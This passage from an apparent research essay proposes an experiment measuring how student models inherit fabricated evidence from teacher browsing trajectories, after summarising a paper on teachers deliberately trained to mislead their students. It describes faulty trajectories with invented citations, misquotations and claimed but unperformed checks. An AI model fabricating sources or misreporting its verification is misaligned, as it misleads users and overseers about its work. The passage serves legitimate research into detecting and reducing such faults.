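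The evidence on overconfidence is weaker. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to be hard to learn from while keeping their own answers accurate. One such teacher, based on Gemma-3-12B, scored 79.1 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, slightly above its original 78.6 percent. But the smaller Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 68.9 to 27.6 percent after learning from this teacher.

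The result shows that a teacher with accurate answers can still produce a very poor student. Some of these students wrote fluent but false answers to questions they had previously got right. The paper's hypothesis is that the teachers had learned to guess confidently, because reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess, and that the students learned this overconfidence from them.

The paper doesn't measure confidence directly. As a sign of the problem, it cites a large gap between how often at least one of 16 attempts is right and how often the majority answer is right. But on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, Gemma-3-4B already had a gap of 33 points before training, compared with 34 points afterwards.

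These students also couldn't reliably carry out the checks they said they should make, a failure closer to a claimed check. Some reached the right intermediate answer, wrote that they should verify it, and then changed it to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same text, they kept the right answer 89 to 95 percent of the time.

These were extreme conditions, however. The researchers designed the teachers to mislead, and the students learned to match their teachers' token probabilities, which goes beyond ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' text. The results show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens with an ordinary teacher.

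### An experiment for browsing

A direct test would train students on browsing trajectories that differ only in their evidence. Every trajectory would end in the right answer.

The experimenter would start with sound trajectories that have passed a log check, a claim check and a human reading, then pair each with a faulty version that has the same question and final answer.

| Fault | Sound version | Faulty version |
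|---|---|---|
| Unopened source | opens two supporting pages and cites both | cites both, but the visit to one of them is missing |
| Invented address | cites an address that a tool returned | cites a similar address that no tool returned |
| Misquotation | copies a sentence from the page | changes a date or verb in the quotation |
| Unperformed check | states which page gives the answer | also claims a comparison with a second source that never happened |

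Small edits like these isolate the fault, but they may not resemble the mistakes a teacher makes by itself. The experimenter could repeat one comparison with natural pairs, in which the teacher answered the same question correctly twice but fabricated evidence in only one of the two trajectories. These trajectories, however, may also differ in length or in how thoroughly the teacher searched. For the edited pairs, adding a harmless sentence to the sound version can keep the lengths equal.

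Each student would train on the same questions and the same number of trajectories. Only the faulty share, or dose, would vary, for example 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. If the student's fault rate $g$ rises roughly in a straight line with the dose $d$, then

$$g(d) = g_0 + \beta d$$

Here $g_0$ is the student's rate after training on clean data. This rate includes old habits and mistakes the student makes by itself. The slope $\beta$ measures how much the student takes over from the training set. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a filter that cuts the faulty share of the training set from 20 to 11 percent would lower the student's rate by 4.5 points. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the same filter would lower it by less than half a point and would hardly be worth using for this purpose.

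The student's rate of fabrication may not rise in proportion to the share of faulty records in its training data. A few faulty records might be enough to cause the behavior, or they might have little effect until they become common. Training on several different shares of faulty records would reveal this, but comparing only clean and fully faulty data would not.

Two additional students could test remedies at the 20 percent dose. One would train with the faulty trajectories removed, and the other with the faulty sentences masked. A third, trained on a random 80 percent of the original set, would show how much of any change comes from having less data.

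#### Testing the students

The test questions should be new, and each should have an answerable and an unanswerable version. A student that finds good sources has little need to invent any, so a test with only answerable questions could miss fabrication. Unanswerable questions show what the student does when its searches fail.

A fixed offline collection lets the experimenter add fictional pages, like those about the Orrin Ford Bridge, and remove the page with the answer for half of the tests. Since the bridge doesn't exist, the student can't have learned its opening date from earlier training. If the student gives a year when the page is missing, it is guessing or making the year up. The right response is to report that it found no date.

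A log check would score the students. It doesn't depend on the model that selected the training data, so it avoids the main weakness of the customer-support comparison. People should also check a sample of the students' output for unsupported claims, without knowing which student produced it.

The results should include the number of answers and citations as well as the fault rate, because a student that cites nothing will have no false citations, and one that refuses every question will appear honest. Measuring accuracy on answerable questions and correct refusals on unanswerable ones would expose both problems.

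#### How many trajectories it needs

Suppose the clean student has a faulty trajectory 10 percent of the time and the student with the highest dose has one 15 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85\big]}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

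test trajectories. The answerable and unanswerable questions each need this many if the experimenter wants a separate result for them. With five doses, that makes 6,800 trajectories.

The number is correct only if the log check makes no errors. If the check finds 80 percent of faulty trajectories and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound ones, the two measured rates will be 9.8 and 13.7 percent. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 1,070 trajectories per arm. The trajectories should also come from different questions, because ten attempts at one question provide less information than one attempt at each of ten questions.

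Testing one student more thoroughly can't correct for an unusual training run. Suppose the fault rates of students trained on the same data with different random seeds have a standard deviation of two percentage points. With one student per dose and 680 trajectories per student, a five-point difference between doses is only 1.5 standard errors. The same amount of testing spread over four students per dose, with 170 trajectories per student, raises that to 2.2 standard errors.

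A well-equipped laboratory could afford the training. Li and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter student on about 55,000 trajectories in eight hours on eight H100 processors, or 64 processor-hours. Training four students at each of five doses would take about 1,280 processor-hours at that scale, and less with a smaller model or training set. Creating and checking the paired trajectories would probably take the most human work.
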